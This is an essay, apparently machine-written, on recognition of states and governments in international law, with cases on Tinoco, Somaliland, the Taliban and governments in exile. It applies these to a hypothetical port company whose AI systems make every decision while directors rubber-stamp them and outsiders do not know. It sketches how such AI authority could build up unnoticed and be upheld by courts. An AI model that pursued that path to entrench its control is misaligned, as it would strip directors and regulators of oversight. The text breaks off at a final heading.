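# How an AI-Controlled Organization Could Come to Be Recognized as Holding Real Authority

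## What counts as recognition, and what counts as real authority?

In international law, recognition is the act by which a state accepts another body as a state, or accepts a group of people as the government of an existing state. In practice, recognition determines who can sign treaties for the country, occupy its embassies and draw on its bank accounts abroad. But unrecognized bodies often govern anyway. They tax, police and run courts, sometimes for decades.

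The idea also applies to smaller bodies and more ordinary acts. A bank that pays out on a director's signature treats the director as entitled to speak for the company. In this wide sense, recognition is any act or settled practice by which others treat a body as entitled to decide, speak or hold property in a given capacity. This is the sense that matters for organizations run by artificial intelligence (AI), because people could start treating an AI system's decisions as binding without any legislature having granted it power, much as they have done with governments that nobody appointed. Scholars of recognition write about states, though, and hardly mention AI, so most conclusions drawn from this comparison are inferences.

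### Control, grant, legitimacy and recognition

In a well-run country four things usually sit in the same hands, which makes it easy to mistake one for another.

Effective control is the ability to have one's decisions carried out, regularly and without a rival. The revolutionary Tinoco government had effective control of Costa Rica for thirty months, although neither the United States nor Britain recognized it. Britain later brought claims based on concessions that government had granted, so the arbitrator, Chief Justice Taft, had to decide whether Tinoco's regime had been Costa Rica's government. Taft held that non-recognition could not outweigh the evidence of control, as the international lawyer James Crawford recounts in *Recognition of states and governments* (2019).

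A formal grant is a law, charter, appointment or contract that expressly gives a body its powers. Two rival Libyan authorities once appointed different men as chair of the Libyan Investment Authority, and both men came before an English court. The British government had recognized neither of these rival authorities. The court adjourned the case, which left both appointments of little use in London for the time being.

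Legitimacy is the quality of deserving to be obeyed, or of being widely believed to deserve it. Myanmar's army overthrew the civilian government in February 2021, and in April a committee representing the elected parliamentarians announced a National Unity Government. Its claim to deserve obedience rested on an election. Yet by early 2022, according to *Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments*, the junta's power looked set to hold. (An election win is also a kind of grant, so this example is less pure than the others.)

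A state can recognize a government that controls nothing. In 1989 the United States recognized the exiled Endara government as the lawful government of Panama, but when it invaded, it relied on self-defence rather than on Endara's consent. *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law* (Anderson, 2025) reports that the State Department's legal adviser later explained that consent alone would have been enough only if Endara had controlled Panamanian territory. The United States therefore did not treat its own recognition as a full substitute for control.

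Real authority requires both effective control and a habit, among the people affected, of treating the decisions as binding. A gang that blocks a road only controls it, while a harbour master whose orders captains follow without argument has authority over the harbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly defines a de facto authority as one that keeps public order and whose commands people generally obey because many of them, or some important group such as officials, think it has the right to give them. Under this definition, the belief of a fairly small group can be enough.

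The habit of obeying may be easily broken. Max Weber, the sociologist who treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe, thought that faith in a social order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or routine does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). If he was right, an organization that people obey only because it is convenient has real but rather fragile authority.

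### Recognizing a state, recognizing a government

The law professor Brad Roth, quoted in Just Security, calls states the "primary units of the global order". Governments are the institutions with standing to act for them. Somaliland seeks recognition as a state. The Taliban seek recognition as the government of Afghanistan, whose statehood is not in question, and Venezuela's rival authorities likewise fought over who spoke for an existing country. Without a recognized state, there may be a legal vacuum. If a state exists but has no recognized government, Crawford notes, the state still owns its property, though somebody may have to look after it for a while.

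An AI system that takes over a company is more like a new government than a new state. The company already exists, with a registered name and a bank account. The takeover changes who makes its decisions, and outsiders may have no reason to ask who that is.

Recognition may be express, as when a foreign minister announces it, or implied from conduct. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht accepted very few acts as implying recognition of a state: a bilateral treaty, the formal opening of diplomatic relations, and probably the issue of an exequatur (a host country's permission for a consul to work). Negotiations, unofficial missions, and attendance at the same conference do not imply it. Governments can therefore deal with a body without recognizing it, but those dealings may still have legal effects. Crawford points out that persistent informal relations may serve as evidence of statehood before an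 international tribunal, and that national courts have sometimes granted sovereign immunity to authorities with which their governments had only limited contact.

Governments also distinguish de jure from de facto recognition. De jure recognition fully accepts a government as the lawful one. De facto recognition accepts it as the one in charge, often with doubts about its origin or whether it will last. Courts have mostly given the two the same effect, but the difference mattered in a case brought by Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia. After Italy conquered Ethiopia, Britain recognized Italy as the de facto government and the emperor as the de jure sovereign. He sued for assets in England and won. Before the appeal, Britain gave Italy de jure recognition as well. The Court of Appeal backdated that recognition, which made the King of Italy the owner of the assets without requiring any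 change in who controlled Ethiopia.

### When does a state exist?

The usual test comes from a treaty signed at Montevideo in December 1933, the International Conference of American States' *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Under Article 1 a state should have

- a permanent population,
- a defined territory,
- a government, and
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

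The list does not include how the government came to power. Only Article 11 addresses origins, by committing the parties not to recognize territory or advantages obtained by force.

Under Article 3, a state exists whether or not other states recognize it. This is the declaratory theory, which holds that a body that meets the criteria is a state and that recognition only acknowledges this. Practice gives the theory a good deal of support. For example, certain Arab governments have long held Israel to the laws of war while refusing to recognize it, which would make little sense if Israel were not a state.

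The main objection is that nobody has shown that the criteria bind states that never signed the treaty. That would require a rule of customary law, meaning a general practice that states follow because they think the law requires it. Robert Kolb and Pavle Kilibarda, in the Lieber Institute's *Statehood in Conflict Classification* (2026), find the evidence for such a rule inadequate. It consists largely of recommendations by an advisory commission on Yugoslavia, rulings by a war-crimes tribunal that declined to call the criteria customary law, and inconsistent decisions of national courts. Crawford, who favours the declaratory view, also concedes the more practical point that statehood is of little use to a body no one will deal with.

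Under the constitutive theory, recognition by other states makes an entity a state. Lauterpacht defended the theory by arguing that somebody has to settle difficult questions of fact and law, and since no impartial body exists to do so, the existing states must. If only a few of them have to agree, the same entity is a state for some countries and not for others, which Lauterpacht himself called a "grotesque spectacle". A country that withheld recognition from its neighbour could also argue that it was free to invade or annex that neighbour. Crawford thinks this conclusion makes the theory impossible to accept.

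Kolb and Kilibarda describe a widespread compromise. In the law of coexistence, which covers matters such as the use of force, a consolidated state is protected whether or not others recognize it. In the law of cooperation, which covers treaties and diplomacy, recognition creates a state's legal standing. If this split carries over to AI-run organizations, the law of cooperation is the relevant part, because such an organization depends on accounts, contracts and deliveries that others must agree to keep supplying.

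### Who does the recognizing?

The first recognizers to consider are foreign ministries and heads of government. In the United States, only the president has the formal power to recognize foreign governments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Britain announced in 1980 that it would stop formally recognizing governments and would decide how to deal with a new regime by asking whether it had effective control and seemed likely to keep it. Nobody coordinates these choices, and Cole, Hachem and Hathaway (2025) observe in *Recognition Rules* that different states and international organizations commonly recognize different governments of the same country.

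Without a clear statement from the Foreign Office, an English judge considers whether the claimant is the constitutional government, how far and how stably it administers the country, what dealings the British government has had with it and, in marginal cases, whether other states recognize it. Judges may also give effect to some everyday laws of regimes their governments reject. Lord Denning was prepared to do so for an unrecognized authority's laws on marriages, divorces and leases. After the Civil War, the US Supreme Court similarly upheld those acts of the Confederate state governments that kept "peace and good order among citizens".

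A 1941 US statute protects a bank from liability over a foreign state's assets if it follows the instructions of whomever the State Department certifies as that state's representative. Anderson writes that in 2022 the Biden administration used this statute to let two former Afghan officials move central bank assets into a trust, while expressly recognizing no government of Afghanistan. The two men could speak for their country only about those assets. Recognition for a single purpose is probably the form an AI-run organization would meet most often.

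The list has to go further for organizations than for states. A company registry that accepts a filing treats the filer as entitled to make it, and a supplier who ships on an automated order treats the order as the company's own. Acceptance by staff may matter most. Chasapis Tassinis (2025), in *Institutional Genealogy as the Foundation for Theorizing International Organizations*, argues that a state exists because people accept that one thing counts as another, such as a document as the constitution or a human being as the head of state. He draws partly on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a legal system depends on officials sharing a practice of applying its rules and on citizens going along with the results. Employees do something similar on a small scale when they treat a scheduling system's output as "the company's decision".

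### Three grades of AI control

Plenty of organizations use AI without being run by it. What separates them is how far people still decide, and there are three grades:

1. AI advises. A person weighs the advice and sometimes rejects it.
2. AI decides and a person signs. The signer is a nominal human head, someone who holds the formal power to decide but regularly approves what the system has decided.
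3. AI decides and nobody can in practice reverse it, whether because no one understands the decision in time or because undoing it would stop the organization working.

An organization is AI-controlled if AI systems make its important decisions and people do not in practice reverse them, whatever its documents say. This includes organizations where people sign the AI systems' decisions as a matter of routine, but not those where AI only gives advice.

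Data protection law already considers, to some extent, whether the person who formally makes a decision has any real part in it. The UK provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended and fully in force since 5 February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The European Union's Court of Justice reached a comparable result in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. Banks formally made the lending decisions, but a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the court treated the score itself as the decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). These rules protect the people affected by decisions and do not settle who runs the bank, but they offer a workable test based on how often the human departs from the machine's output.

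The signing grade is already common in some kinds of work. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator reported that the more than 30 employers it had engaged with about automated recruitment often rely solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. But hiring is only one of a firm's functions, so automating it does not give the tools control of the whole firm.

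A hypothetical company has a contract to run a port. AI systems assign the berths, set the order of the customs queue, release payments and make all the company's other decisions, but no law, charter or contract gives the AI systems any powers of their own.

### Power first, recognition afterwards

State practice suggests that the AI systems could hold authority over the port even though nobody granted it to them. Taft relied on control in finding that a government existed. Britain's 1980 policy depends on whether a regime has control and how long it is likely to keep it. Anderson reports broad international agreement that a regime in effective control is entitled to be treated as the state's government, even where others withhold formal recognition. Roth (2011), in *Secessions, Coups and the International Rule of Law*, calls this doctrine "unappealing at its core", since it amounts to respecting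 the outcome of "trials by ordeal". Recognition often comes after a body already holds power, and a body with that power can wait for formal recognition.

Pavlopoulos (2025) argues in *Identifying Governments in International Law* that since the early 1990s, control has no longer been sufficient where a rival has a valid claim under the existing constitution and is not a puppet. Haiti's ousted government kept its status as the government from 1991 to 1994 on that basis, and Adama Barrow gained that status in The Gambia in 2016 while his opponent still held the country. Some writers give control a larger role, but these cases are hard to explain without a rule of this kind.

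At the port, the directors have the constitutional claim to authority. If they dispute the AI systems' decisions, banks and customs officers can turn to them instead, and the formal grant of authority begins to matter. But if the directors sign whatever they are sent, there is no rival authority, and banks and customs officers have no reason to look for one.

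## How do breakaway states and de facto regimes govern without recognition?

Somaliland and the Taliban have both governed for years with almost no recognition. Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, is a breakaway state, meaning a territory that has declared independence and governs itself, but that few or no countries recognize as a state. The Taliban are a de facto regime, meaning that they govern Afghanistan but nearly all other countries decline to recognize them as its lawful government. One member of the United Nations (UN) has recognized Somaliland, and one has recognized the Taliban. Their other foreign dealings, which now include a good deal of trade, paperwork and diplomacy, are engagement without recognition, in which outsiders deal with them regularly but refuse to recognize them.

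### Somaliland

Britain ruled Somaliland as a protectorate until 26 June 1960, when it became independent. Five days later it merged with its southern neighbour to form the Somali Republic. The union went badly, and on 18 May 1991, after the fall of the military ruler Siad Barre, a northern rebel group called the Somali National Movement declared the north independent again.

Somaliland's voters adopted a constitution by referendum, and its new government set up its own currency, army and police. In *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition*, the legal scholar Mahemud Tekuya also credits it with holding free elections and keeping the peace in a turbulent region. Somaliland opened offices in London, Washington, Brussels, Nairobi and several other capitals, and Ethiopia, Kenya, Turkey, Denmark and Taiwan opened offices of various kinds in Somaliland. Ethiopia, Kenya, Djibouti and South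 Africa accept its passports, and Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates have signed agreements with it. None of these countries has recognized it, except possibly Taiwan, whose position is unclear.

Through these dealings, governments that were careful not to recognize Somaliland have supplied some of the evidence that it is a state. The last of the four Montevideo criteria for statehood is the capacity to enter into relations with other states, and Tekuya argues that Somaliland meets it because it already has such relations.

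The African Union (AU), the organization of the continent's states, received much the same advice from its own officials in 2005. According to the summary in the African Union's *AU Fact-Finding Mission to Somaliland (30 April to 4 May 2005)*, its deputy chairperson led a team there that spring. The team noted that Somaliland's 1960 union with Somalia had never been ratified, and it urged the AU to find a special method for the case. *The African Union mission that recommended Somaliland's independence* (Plaut, 2025) reproduces a passage in which the team called Somaliland's search for recognition "historically unique and self-justified". The AU still treats Somaliland as part of Somalia.

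Ethiopia came closer than any other state to recognizing Somaliland. In January 2024 it signed a memorandum under which it would recognize Somaliland in return for a lease on a stretch of coast for its navy. That December it instead reaffirmed Somalia's territorial integrity in a declaration made in Ankara.

Somaliland controlled less land when Israel recognized it than it had a few years earlier. Its forces put down protests in the city of Las Anood in 2023 with much bloodshed, and clan fighters responded by driving its administration out of the provinces of Sool and Sanaag. *Israel's Recognition of Somaliland Heightens Tensions in the Horn of Africa* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that the new authorities there accept Somalia's sovereignty and that the area became a state within Somalia in July 2025. If control alone earned recognition, one would expect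 Somaliland to have been recognized sooner, when it held more land.

### Israel's recognition and the reaction to it

On 26 December 2025, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he, his foreign minister and Somaliland's president had signed a joint declaration. He said it was "in the spirit of the Abraham Accords", the agreements that opened relations between Israel and several Arab states (Majumdar, 2025, *Israel becomes first nation to recognize Somaliland*).

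Israel gave its legal reasons three days later at an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council. Its representative argued that Somaliland had met the Montevideo criteria since 1991, and that Israel had been one of 35 countries to recognize the independent Somaliland of 1960. In Israel's view, recognition merely acknowledged "a long-established reality", according to the UN meeting record *Israel's Recognition of Somaliland Triggers Sharp Divides*.

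These reasons applied equally in 2005 and 2015, so they do not explain the timing. PISM attributes the decision to Israel's conflict with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the part of Yemen across the water. Somaliland is a convenient place from which to operate against them, and its leaders were ready to meet Israel's expectations because they were anxious to regain credibility after the defeat at Las Anood. On this account, Israel recognized Somaliland because of a military interest, and Somaliland's long record of government made the decision defensible.

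The AU objected at once. Its Peace and Security Council met on 6 January 2026, called on Israel to revoke the recognition, and declared that any attempt by outsiders to redraw a member's territory was "null, void, and without legal effect". The *Communique on the preservation of the sovereignty, territorial integrity, unity, and stability* (2026) bases this position on a rule from a July 1964 summit in Cairo, where African governments promised to respect the borders they had inherited at independence in order to discourage both annexation and secession.

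Somaliland answers that it was an independent country for five days in 1960, so the borders it claims are inherited too. A South African government statement of 29 December, DIRCO's *South Africa reaffirms commitment to Somalia's sovereignty and regional stability* (2025), distinguishes decolonisation, which restores sovereignty, from secession, which dismantles it. On that view, Somaliland's chance to claim independence through decolonisation passed when it joined the union that formed Somalia. South Africa nevertheless continues to accept Somaliland's passports.

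Tekuya thinks the AU and Israel are both right about recognizing Somaliland, each within its own legal system. AU members have agreed by treaty not to recognize a breakaway region unless the parent state consents, as Ethiopia did for Eritrea in 1993 and Sudan did for South Sudan in 2011. Israel is not a member and has made no such promise. General international law forbids recognition only if it is premature or the new state was created by an unlawful act such as invasion, and he finds that neither applies here. His argument is mostly persuasive, but he treats Sool and Sanaag as a border dispute with a neighbouring region, which understates what Somaliland lost there. A state must consistently control some territory, even if its borders are unsettled.

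By late 2026 no other UN member had followed Israel. The United States defended Israel's right to recognize whom it chose but said its own policy had not changed. Many Muslim countries did not want to be seen supporting Israel's regional policy, and PISM reports that Saudi Arabia pressed governments in the region to hold back. Even Ethiopia and South Sudan did not offer the support observers had expected.

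On 12 October 2026, at a campaign rally in Ohio, President Trump said that Somaliland was "a totally different country" from Somalia and ought to change its name. Only the president can recognize a state on behalf of the United States, but he made the remark while discussing American domestic politics and immigration, and allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) notes that it was not an announcement about recognition. Somaliland's presidency nonetheless "warmly" welcomed what it called the American president's recognition of a distinct country, and Somalia's government demanded respect for its sovereignty, according to allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026). On 25 November, Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia's Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026) reported that the United States still recognized Somalia's sovereignty over Somaliland.

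After Israel recognized Somaliland, the two exchanged ambassadors, and in June 2026 Somaliland's president made his first state visit to Israel to open an embassy (New Vision, *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem*, 2026). But recognition also damaged Somaliland's relations with Djibouti, which had for years issued its own passports to Somaliland's officials so that they could travel. Djibouti stopped issuing the passports and froze the officials' bank accounts. PISM argues that Somaliland's undefined status had been useful to the whole region because neighbours could work with it without taking sides. Once Israel formally recognized Somaliland, they had to take a side, and Djibouti sided with Somalia.

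### The Taliban

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Many Western countries said they wanted to see human rights reforms before recognizing the Taliban as Afghanistan's government (Agence France-Presse, *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy*, 2026).

Five years later the Taliban had made few concessions and had a functioning foreign service. The main formal steps, most of them listed in Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026), were these:

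- September 2023: a new Chinese ambassador presents his credentials in Kabul.
- January 2024: President Xi Jinping accepts the credentials of the Taliban's ambassador, Bilal Karimi.
- August 2024: the Taliban's ambassador to the UAE presents his credentials to its president.
- November 2024: Uzbekistan's ambassador presents credentials in Kabul.
- July 2025: Russia recognizes the Taliban government.
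- November and December 2025: ambassadors from the UAE and Qatar present credentials in Kabul.
- November 2026: Belarus's ambassador, who will not live in Afghanistan, does the same.

Four countries have accepted Taliban ambassadors: China, the UAE, Uzbekistan and Russia. Only Russia has recognized the government that sent them.

It is unclear what the other three think they have done. Lauterpacht counted formally opening diplomatic relations among the few acts that imply recognition, and receiving an ambassador at the presidential palace looks rather similar. But he was writing about the recognition of states. Diplomatic relations belong to states and survive a change of government, so China, which already had relations with Afghanistan, could accept a new envoy without opening them. This distinction is legally defensible, and it also allows a government to give the Taliban nearly everything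 an ordinary government gets while denying that it has recognized them.

Other countries use less conspicuous methods. Norway and Nicaragua have appointed ambassadors who live elsewhere, and the United States and Spain run their Afghan embassies from Doha. Former diplomats told Tolo News, an Afghan broadcaster, that such arrangements let a country talk to Kabul and follow up on trade and security without recognition, according to Prokerala's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026). The ceremony can also be scaled down. Afghanistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *The Non-Resident Ambassador of Belarus to Afghanistan Presented a Copy* that Belarus's envoy handed the foreign minister a copy of his letter of credence. Germany reportedly approved visas for four more Afghan diplomats in November 2026. German officials have repeatedly stressed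 that such technical cooperation is not political recognition, according to Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026).

Governments maintain contact with the Taliban for practical reasons. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* lists trade, security and migration. Central Asian governments, for instance, want routes through Afghanistan to ports farther south, and only the Taliban can offer them because it controls the roads.

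Aaron Zelin's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* (Washington Institute, 2026) tracks the Taliban's diplomatic contacts since the fall of Kabul. The number of announced engagements rose for three years, peaked in late 2024 and then settled at a steady level. By then the Taliban had met most of the countries willing to meet them, and they gradually moved from meetings to standing mechanisms such as consulates, joint commissions and trade councils. Zelin judges this deepening to be "far harder to reverse" than the earlier spread to more countries. A joint commission has members, a calendar and unfinished business, so it continues until somebody decides to end it, whereas somebody has to decide to hold each new meeting.

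His figures also show that Iran has overtaken China as the Taliban's most frequent partner, with Turkey, Qatar and Uzbekistan in the next tier, and that India has risen from token contact to eighth place. The Western share of the Taliban's annual diplomatic activity fell from about one-sixth to one-twentieth. Zelin concludes that proximity and material interest decided who dealt with Kabul, and that the most frequent partners were those least inclined to raise awkward subjects. He counts announced engagements, so his data probably omit private contacts, and Western governments have more reason than most to keep theirs private. Even so, Western conditions did not stop the Taliban from finding partners elsewhere. Outsiders still have some leverage, including through Afghanistan's seat at the UN and American financial licences.

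### A ladder of dealings

Put side by side, the two histories suggest a ladder with five rungs. Each commits the outsider to somewhat more than the one below.

| Rung | Somaliland | The Taliban | Did it take a declared decision to recognize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Offices in London, Washington and other capitals | Visits to Kabul by envoys from China, Japan, Britain and others | No |
| Working agreements | Agreements with Ethiopia and the UAE | Joint commissions and trade councils | No |
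| Acceptance of documents and official acts | Passports accepted by Ethiopia, Kenya, Djibouti and South Africa | Consulates abroad, whose papers the host countries presumably accept | No |
| Exchange of accredited envoys | With Israel, after recognition | With China, the UAE and Uzbekistan | No for the Taliban; yes for Somaliland |
| Formal recognition | Israel, December 2025 | Russia, July 2025 | Yes |

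The Taliban climbed four of the five rungs without any government declaring that it recognized them, while Somaliland climbed three. Somaliland did not reach the fourth because an ambassador represents a state, so a government that accepted one from Somaliland would have found it hard to deny that it was recognizing Somaliland as a state. The Taliban could take over embassies that Afghanistan already had.

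A de facto regime starts to gain standing by controlling something that outsiders need, such as a road, a coastline or the readmission of migrants. An official with a practical problem contacts whoever can solve it. If the arrangement works, the two sides write it down, and it leads to permits, passports and stamped forms that other offices must accept or reject. Rejecting them creates work and strands travellers. After some years, there are enough of these matters to justify a permanent representative. Nobody has to decide at any stage whether the regime deserves to govern, and most of the people involved would not have the power to decide it.

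A body can also lose standing it has gained. Ethiopia backed out of its promise within the year, and Djibouti withdrew its favours within weeks. Limited recognition seems most secure where many offices depend on it, as with the Taliban's commissions, and least secure where it depends on one neighbour's goodwill.

An AI-controlled organization would probably start with more acceptance than either of these. At the hypothetical port whose AI systems make all the decisions, shipping lines already have contracts with the company and customs officers already accept its papers. Like the Taliban in Afghanistan's embassies, the AI systems would inherit the standing of an existing body. They might also meet less resistance. Germany knows it is dealing with the Taliban and can attach a disclaimer to every visa. A shipping line that receives a berth assignment may not know that AI made the decision and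 that nobody at the company could have reversed it, so it would have no reason to add a disclaimer. This is an inference from the two cases, and it depends on the company's directors not objecting.

### How courts treat the acts of unrecognized rulers

People under an unrecognized regime still marry, have children, buy houses and die. Usually only the regime's own offices can register these events. Courts elsewhere then have to decide whether to treat the regime's certificates as valid.

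The Tinoco arbitration of 1923 established that an unrecognized government can bind its country. After Tinoco fell from power in Costa Rica, the restored government passed a law in 1922 annulling his contracts. Britain took up the claims of two companies that stood to lose by the law, the Royal Bank of Canada and the holder of an oil concession. Costa Rica objected that Britain could not rely on Tinoco's acts because it had never recognized his government. Taft, the arbitrator, gave more weight to Tinoco's actual control of the country than to Britain's non-recognition.

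Taft rejected the objection. He reasoned that non-recognition is much weaker evidence when other countries have withheld recognition because they disapprove of how the government came to power, since their disapproval does not show who was running the country.

Yet both claims failed. The oil concession included tax privileges that Tinoco's own constitution required both chambers of the legislature to approve, and only one had. The bank had supplied money in the regime's last weeks that it must have known was for the personal use of Tinoco and his brother. Control let the regime make binding contracts, but Taft held it to its own rules and would not protect a counterparty that knew of the wrongdoing. If courts ever treat the decisions of an AI-controlled organization in the same way, a bank that knew the human signatories weren't making the decisions might be in a weaker position than one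 that had been deceived.

Namibia was a harder case because the occupying government had no right to be in the territory. South Africa had administered Namibia under an international mandate, and it stayed after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In a 1971 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found South Africa's presence illegal and told UN members to treat its official acts concerning Namibia as invalid. The court made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, whose effects other countries could ignore "only to the detriment of the inhabitants".

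The reasoning is that refusing to recognize these acts would mainly harm the inhabitants, who did not choose the regime and had no other registry to go to. Declaring their marriages void would punish them for living where they did and barely affect the government at fault. The European Court of Human Rights took this further in *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), which concerned the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, a breakaway state that only Turkey recognizes. The court observed that life goes on for the inhabitants and that the local authorities, including their courts, have to make it tolerable. It reasoned that ignoring everything those authorities did would strip the inhabitants of their rights whenever an international body discussed them. American judges had reasoned similarly about the everyday acts of the Confederate states.

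The exception has limits. In *Anastasiou* (1994), the European Court of Justice considered certificates that officials in northern Cyprus had issued for exports of citrus fruit and potatoes. The court ruled that Britain must reject them, even though this hurt growers. It reasoned that the system relied on customs and plant-health authorities in the two countries being able to check with each other, which was impossible with authorities that no member state recognized. A marriage certificate records a past event, but foreign officials who accept an export certificate must also trust the issuer about the next shipment.

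Lack of recognition can also make property rights uncertain. In *Luther v. Sagor*, an English judge refused in 1920 to give effect to the Soviet confiscation of a company's timber because Britain had not recognized the Soviet government. Britain then recognized it de facto, and in 1921 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Britain's recognition had changed who owned the timber under English law.

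These rulings protect ordinary people, but they also help the regime somewhat. If foreign courts accept its marriage certificates, people have a reason to use its registry offices, and those who do get into the habit of treating its decisions as binding, which adds to its real authority. The judges appear to have thought that protecting people justified this effect, and it is difficult to see how else they could have done so. A court asked to reverse years of cargo releases and wage payments by an AI-run port would face a similar choice, and would probably uphold most of them to protect the shippers and dockers.

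### What becomes of de facto states

*De Facto States in International Politics (1945–2011)* (2014), by the political scientist Adrian Florea, provides the evidence needed to check whether Somaliland's long survival is a fluke. It lists 34 separatist bodies from those years that controlled some territory with a permanent population, carried out at least basic functions of government, lacked recognition and lasted at least two years.

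In a later article, *De Facto States* (2017), Florea compared their fates. Some persist, as Northern Cyprus does. Sri Lanka destroyed Tamil Eelam by force, while Aceh returned to Indonesia under a peace agreement. A few, including Eritrea, became internationally recognized states. Florea attributes much of the variation to how much military help the separatists get from abroad, how much governing they do, how divided their movement is, and how much influence rival players within the parent state have over its decisions. The study covers only 34 cases, so its statistical evidence is limited, but it suggests that governing affects a de facto state's fate, as foreign military help does.

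Bridget Coggins studied which separatist movements became states, using data on more than 250 movements active between 1931 and 2000, in *Friends in High Places* (2011) and then in the book *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century* (2014). She found that the backing of the great powers was decisive, and that control of territory, the traditional explanation, left much unexplained. The great powers mostly chose which movements to back based on their own interests, such as weakening a rival, not encouraging separatists in their own provinces, and coordinating with one another.

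Somaliland's history counts against the objection that great powers like to back winners, so that their support partly reflects success that was coming anyway. Somaliland ran its own affairs for more than thirty years, by most accounts better than Somalia did, and no great power recognized it. The country that finally did is a middling power with few friends in the region, and no other country has followed. The lack of great-power recognition is also why Somaliland's leaders seized so eagerly on a joke at a rally in Ohio. The Taliban have a far worse reputation, yet one permanent member of the Security Council has recognized them and another has accredited their ambassador.

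## What can recognition do for a government that has lost control?

Some governments, unlike the Taliban, are accepted as lawful by other countries but do not govern. A government in exile is based abroad and does not control its country, but some states still recognize it as that country's government.

Recognition gives a government that has lost control of its country real powers. Stefan Talmon (1999), in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, notes that a recognized government can make binding commitments for the state, dispose of the state's assets abroad, protect its citizens, and represent it in court and at international organizations. It can also consent to foreign troops entering the country to expel whoever is running it. Talmon counted some 75 bodies that had claimed since 1914 to be governments while in exile. At least one state recognized 41 of them.

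### Who qualifies?

Talmon draws four tests from what states did in these cases. The first is that there must be a state for the government to represent. No country recognizes the Dalai Lama's exiled administration as the government of Tibet, and Talmon thinks one reason is that doing so would imply that Tibet is a sovereign state and not part of China.

An exiled government must also be representative, and since it has no territory, it has to show this by some means other than control. If it fled a foreign invasion, other states presume that it still speaks for its people, even if it was autocratic. The Emir of Kuwait had ruled by decree since 1986 but kept his recognition when Iraq invaded in 1990. The Khmer Rouge, under whom more than a million Cambodians died, lost the country to a Vietnamese invasion in January 1979, yet their government and the coalition that succeeded it held Cambodia's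 UN seat until 1990. A government formed abroad, however, has to produce evidence of support. Britain gave Edvard Beneš's Czechoslovak government in London only de facto recognition in July 1940, partly because he had not united the exiles. Britain granted full recognition a year later, after he promised to include Slovaks and Sudeten Germans.

A government in exile can depend on its host country and still count as independent. Beneš's government did, even though British credits paid for it and the Treasury therefore had to approve every mission it sent abroad. A government fails the test of independence only if it is a puppet, meaning that its host systematically and permanently controls its decisions on a wide range of important matters. Talmon's example of a puppet is Marshal Pétain's French government, which the Germans housed at Sigmaringen in the last months of the Second World War.

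Finally, the government in the capital must owe its position to a breach of international law, such as an invasion. Otherwise, Talmon argues, recognizing its exiled rival is unlawful interference in another country's affairs. Neither an ordinary coup nor a terrible human rights record counts as such a breach. In Burma, the opposition won the 1990 election overwhelmingly, but the army refused to hand over power. Elected members of parliament formed a government in exile that December, and no state had recognized it by the time Talmon wrote.

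Coups have been the hardest cases for Talmon's account. Many states went on recognizing the elected presidents of Haiti and Sierra Leone after soldiers overthrew them in the 1990s. Talmon thought this was unlawful in principle, unless the country had made a binding commitment to stay democratic. He noted that foreign governments recognized the winners of other coups that decade, in The Gambia, Niger and Congo-Brazzaville. Pavlopoulos (2024), in *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*, thinks the law now favours constitutional governments, which keep their status even without control as long as they maintain their claim.

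According to Pavlopoulos, someone who holds office under the country's own law can maintain their claim simply by not resigning. President Hadi of Yemen retracted his resignation in February 2015, and virtually all states accepted him as president until he handed over his powers in April 2022, even though rebels held the capital throughout.

Pavlopoulos had 25 more years of state practice to draw on, and his rule fits the later cases better. But the two accounts differ more over how exile begins than over how it ends. Talmon expects other states to eventually recognize even a government installed by an invader, provided it can sustain itself after the invader leaves. Under Pavlopoulos' rule, the exiles can keep their recognition for longer, but they lose it entirely if they give up their claim.

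### Norway and Poland

Norway's king and ministers sailed for Britain in June 1940, having already requisitioned the country's merchant fleet of roughly a thousand ships. An English court upheld the requisition in 1942. The fleet made the exiled government useful to the Allies and covered much of its expenses. The king and ministers returned home in 1945 because Germany had surrendered.

Poland's government also spent the war in London. In early July 1945 Britain and the United States withdrew recognition from it and recognized a Soviet-sponsored rival in Warsaw. Talmon reports that 24 states still had diplomatic relations with the London government that October and about ten still recognized it in 1952. The Vatican was the last to stop, in 1958. The exiles carried on without any recognition until December 1990, when their last president gave his insignia of office to Lech Wałęsa, who had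 just won an election in Poland.

### Why English courts follow the Foreign Office

A government in exile often needs a foreign court to confirm what it owns. Under England's "one voice" rule, a court will not form its own view of who governs a country if ministers have already stated theirs. Lord Atkin gave the best-known statement of the rule in 1939, when he wrote that the state "cannot speak with two voices" on such a matter.

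The courts had already applied the rule in *Luther v. Sagor*, the case about the confiscated Soviet timber. The Court of Appeal reversed the first judge, though it did not think he had made a mistake. He had relied on the Foreign Office's letters, and the Foreign Office had issued a new one by the time of the appeal.

The rule is sensible because ministers conduct foreign relations, and they could hardly do so if judges kept announcing that some other government was in charge abroad. Under the rule, a minister's written statement about which government is recognized can also decide who owns a cargo. British ministers have seldom issued such statements since 1980, but they did so for Venezuela.

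### Two boards and 31 tonnes of gold

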